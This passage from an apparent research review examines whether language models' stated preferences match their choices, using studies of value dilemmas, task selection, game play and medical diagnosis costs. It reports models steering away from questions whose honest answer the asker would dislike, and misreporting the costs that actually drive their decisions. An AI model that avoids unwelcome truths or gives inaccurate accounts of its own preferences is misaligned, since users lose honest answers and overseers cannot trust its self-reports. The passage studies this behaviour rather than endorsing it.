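| In the abstract questions and the dilemmas | Near zero or negative for many models |

The models and values were the same throughout. Mahajan and colleagues discard neutral answers before ranking the values, so letting models give neutral answers to the abstract questions removes comparisons where a model has no clear priority. When models are forced to choose in those comparisons, their answers are close to noise, and dropping those answers raises the correlation.

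Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas can leave too few choices to rank a model's values. If a model answers "it depends" 95% of the time, only 150 of the 3,000 dilemmas remain to rank 16 values, so a correlation near zero doesn't show that the model acts against its stated values. But 0.7 isn't the true correlation either, because it comes from ignoring many of the model's answers about values while still forcing it to choose in every dilemma.

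"It depends" may be the most accurate answer a model can give when asked whether it ranks privacy above truthfulness. Like Lindblom's administrator with his two budgets, it might have no general ranking of the two and still choose consistently between particular ways of handling a patient's records.

Mahajan and colleagues also gave each model its own stated ranking and told it to follow that order strictly in the dilemmas. This often made the model's choices match its ranking less closely. A few small models improved modestly, while the Claude models consistently got worse.

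### Choosing a task and then doing it

Wang and colleagues object that Gu and colleagues' driverless car was only hypothetical, so the model faced no consequences. In their own experiments, 20 models from ten providers had to name the task they preferred and then start work on it.

In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as sorting 40 or 80 words. They chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words or converting temperatures, than for creative ones, such as writing metaphors. The difference was larger in more capable models.

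Another experiment used 180 real questions from Quora and 20 that Wang and colleagues call "leisure" questions. To create these, they let models write about anything they liked, then had a model invent questions that would prompt similar texts. Nearly every model liked the leisure questions best, ahead of requests to explain a concept or fix a problem. Requests for recommendations or ethical judgments ranked near the bottom.

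Models also avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. Wang and colleagues estimated this effect at −310 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. If a model would otherwise choose a question half the time, an effect of that size would reduce this to about 14%.

The remaining experiment offered pairs of professional tasks. Models tended to choose scientific and technical work and to avoid real estate. Wang and colleagues stopped each answer after 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) to save money, but the models had no information about this limit when they chose.

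Some of these choices depended heavily on the order of the options. With professional tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by odds of 257 to 1. Wang and colleagues randomised the order and estimated this bias separately from the preferences. On the Quora questions, more capable models were less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. With professional tasks, that trend was weak and no longer statistically significant once Wang and colleagues excluded the models with the strongest order biases.

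Requiring a model to do the task rules out declarations that it never has to act on. Sorting 80 words takes up a person's time, but nobody knows whether a model loses anything that matters to it by doing the same. The study also can't measure a gap between statements and choices, because it didn't collect stated preferences separately.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), Zhou and Ackerman asked seven models to choose between pairs of religions, animals, countries and policies. A single ranking for each model and subject predicted 94.4% of the choices they had not used to build it. According to Wang and colleagues, Zhou and Ackerman then tried to use these preferences to get better work out of the models, but found no reliable effect. Even very consistent choices may therefore be of little use for predicting how hard a model will work. The model may not value the outcomes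 it prefers, or it may not believe that its work will bring them about.

### Telling a model its payoffs

An analyst can also try to give a model an objective instead of discovering one. A prompt in *LLM Strategic Reasoning* (2025) tells a model to maximise the number it gets from a matrix. If the model adopts that objective, its payoffs are as certain as the value of Cason and Plott's $2 card, and the analyst can compare its play with the equilibrium.

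Simple instructions have some effect on how models play. *FAIRGAME* (2025) told models that they were "selfish" or "cooperative" before a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. When both agents were selfish, the results matched the prediction of mutual defection, and selfish agents exploited cooperative ones. Less common objectives may be harder to instil. *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios* (2024) describes an experiment in which models told to be altruistic often didn't play altruistically.

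Models can also play differently after changes that leave the game the same, such as multiplying every payoff by the same positive number. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that GPT-4o became more selfish as the payoffs shrank, while Mistral Large defected more as they grew. Switching from English to Vietnamese often reversed which models did well. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) extends the test to ten payoff scales and five languages, with 200,000 decisions by five models.

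The names of the actions can matter even more. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had four open models play 50-round games against copies of themselves. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator nothing. The models could see these payoffs and had to answer without reasoning first. They cooperated at the following rates:

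| Prompt | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named as a Prisoner's Dilemma | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Presented as a neutral task | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neutral task, with actions renamed "Circle" and "Square" | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

Full cooperation doesn't by itself show that the larger models ignored their payoffs. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos compare play with the equilibrium of a single round, but over 50 rounds, two models that cooperate get 150 each, while two that defect get 50 each. The larger models also soon defected when they played Llama-3-8B, which defected, so their cooperation wasn't unconditional.

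The effect of renaming the actions is harder to reconcile with a fixed objective, because the names don't change what the players can win. An analyst could count the word "cooperate" as part of the payoff, but without independent evidence that the models value the word, this would only restate the result.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos then generated 48 games at random and gave the actions neutral names. Qwen2.5-72B came close to an equilibrium in 42% of them, Qwen2.5-32B in 17%, Llama-3-8B in 8% and Llama-3-70B in none. They conclude that models fail to play equilibria because particular words trigger a process that suppresses such play, not because the models lack the ability. But the results with neutral names suggest that the models also lacked ability.

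These are older models. Llama-3-70B almost always defected in the named Prisoner's Dilemma when it could reason step by step, so newer models that reason before answering may follow their payoffs more closely. For the models tested so far, an instructed objective predicts play in some familiar games, but an analyst who knows only the objective and the payoffs will often mispredict what the model does.

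### Three explanations of a gap

A model's statements and choices may differ because it has a stable preference but misreports it. It may instead have no stable preference, so that incidental details determine both its statements and its choices. The researchers' method may also create the difference, for example by forcing answers or by comparing a principle with a case the principle was never meant to cover.

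A medical example shows how to tell these apart. Suppose a model decides whether to diagnose an illness, and missing a sick patient is *k* times as bad as a false alarm. If the model thinks the probability of illness is *p*, it should make the diagnosis when *kp* is greater than 1 − *p*. This threshold is 10% when *k* is 9 and 20% when *k* is 4.

Suppose the model says that *k* is 9 but makes the diagnosis only when *p* is above 20%. If it keeps this threshold for new patients, whatever the wording and the order of the options, it has a stable preference and misreports it. If the threshold changes when we list the symptoms in a different order, the model has no stable preference about these cases. If it says 9 when asked about illness in general but 4 when asked about these patients, the gap between its stated preference and its choices came from asking about illness in general.

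To compare what a model says it prefers with what it chooses, researchers need to ask about the same options that the model will face and allow the same answers in both tasks. They also need to vary details that shouldn't matter and check whether the model's report or its past choices better predict its new choices.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, come closest to this. They gave GPT-5 (with high and minimal reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout cases of possible heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. Each model estimated the probability of the condition and, separately, chose to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. They then worked out which costs would best explain each model's decisions. They also asked the model to state its costs, both in general and for particular patients, and told it to adopt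 different ones.

The models' decisions were largely but not perfectly consistent with a single set of costs. All the models had trouble describing those costs and adopting the ones they were told to use. The costs inferred from decisions described later actions much better than the stated costs did. This is fairly good evidence of misreporting, because the question and the decisions concerned the same trade-off. This evidence still depends on the models' own probability estimates, although Yamin and colleagues found similar results when they asked for the estimates in other ways.

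The five studies apply the test to different extents:

| Study | Same options in statements and choices | Details varied | Prediction of new choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | No, principles against cases | Wording of the abstract questions | No |
| Shen and colleagues | No, values against actions | Wording in both tasks | No |
| Mahajan and colleagues | Same values, but in different settings | Wording, and whether neutral answers are allowed | No |
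| Wang and colleagues | No separate statements | Order of the options | No |
| Yamin and colleagues | Yes | Ways of asking for probabilities | Yes, after new instructions |

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the predictive part of the test to games, much as Healy did with people. It uses a model's answers to questions to estimate the weight of its own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality and the environment in the model's preferences, then uses those estimates to predict the final round of play. That round has no later moves to plan for, so poor planning can't explain a wrong prediction. The predictions still differed from actual play, most consistently in how much money the model itself ended up with.

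Method probably explains much of the gap in the earlier studies, since Mahajan and colleagues changed it so much by allowing neutral answers. Instability explains Llama 3.3 70B's tendency to choose the first option, and probably the effect of renaming the actions in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The evidence for misreporting is strongest in Yamin and colleagues' medical cases. All three explanations may apply to the same model, depending on what researchers ask it.

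Measurements inside a model could provide evidence that doesn't depend on what it says or chooses. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that most of Llama-3-8B's layers leaned towards defection before later ones swung sharply towards cooperation. By changing the strength of one internal signal, they could move the model's probability of cooperating from zero to 92.5%. But when they repeated the search with new prompts, they found a different signal, and setting its strength in the same way had little effect. Such methods may show what drives a particular choice before they can identify a stable preference.

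### What training leaves open

Wang and colleagues call many of the preferences they found "emergent", meaning that training objectives don't easily explain them. For example, models were averse to tedious work even though developers often reward them for doing it, and their aversion to real estate has no obvious source in training. Other preferences are easier to explain. Models preferred questions where they could be very helpful and avoided those where an answer might do harm, as their developers intended. Wang and colleagues suggest that models avoid unwelcome truths because they were trained on human ratings, which had earlier taught models to flatter people.

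The lack of an obvious explanation for a preference is weak evidence that training had no part in it. Wang and colleagues couldn't tell at which stage of training a preference arose, because they had no access to the models from before they were trained to be assistants. Models first learn to predict text written by people, who often complain about tedious work, so an aversion to such work might come from that text.

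The aversion might also come from rewards later in training. All the tedious tasks in the experiment had answers that a program could check, and the creative ones didn't. Suppose a model sorts each word correctly 99% of the time, and a scorer accepts only perfect lists. The model has a 67% chance of success with 40 words, but only 45% with 80. If training ever let a model choose how much to attempt, it would have rewarded shorter lists but not shorter sets of metaphors. However, more capable models showed a stronger aversion even though they make fewer mistakes, which counts against this explanation. Researchers could test it with tedious tasks that have no right answer.

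In most training, however, developers probably assign a model a task and score the result, without letting it choose between tasks. A model that would rather sort 40 words than 80 can earn full marks on whichever list it is assigned. As in CoinRun, the reward therefore doesn't favour a preference for shorter or longer lists. An analyst could use the reward to predict that the model will sort a list competently, but not which list it will choose.

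The model's account may not settle the question either, because the model could misdescribe its preference, as the models in the medical cases did, or have none until someone offers it the two lists. Its past choices between similar lists are probably a better guide, if the analyst has varied the lists' order and wording. But past choices may be no better than the model's account if the new choice involves something those lists didn't, such as a user who urgently needs all 80 words sorted.
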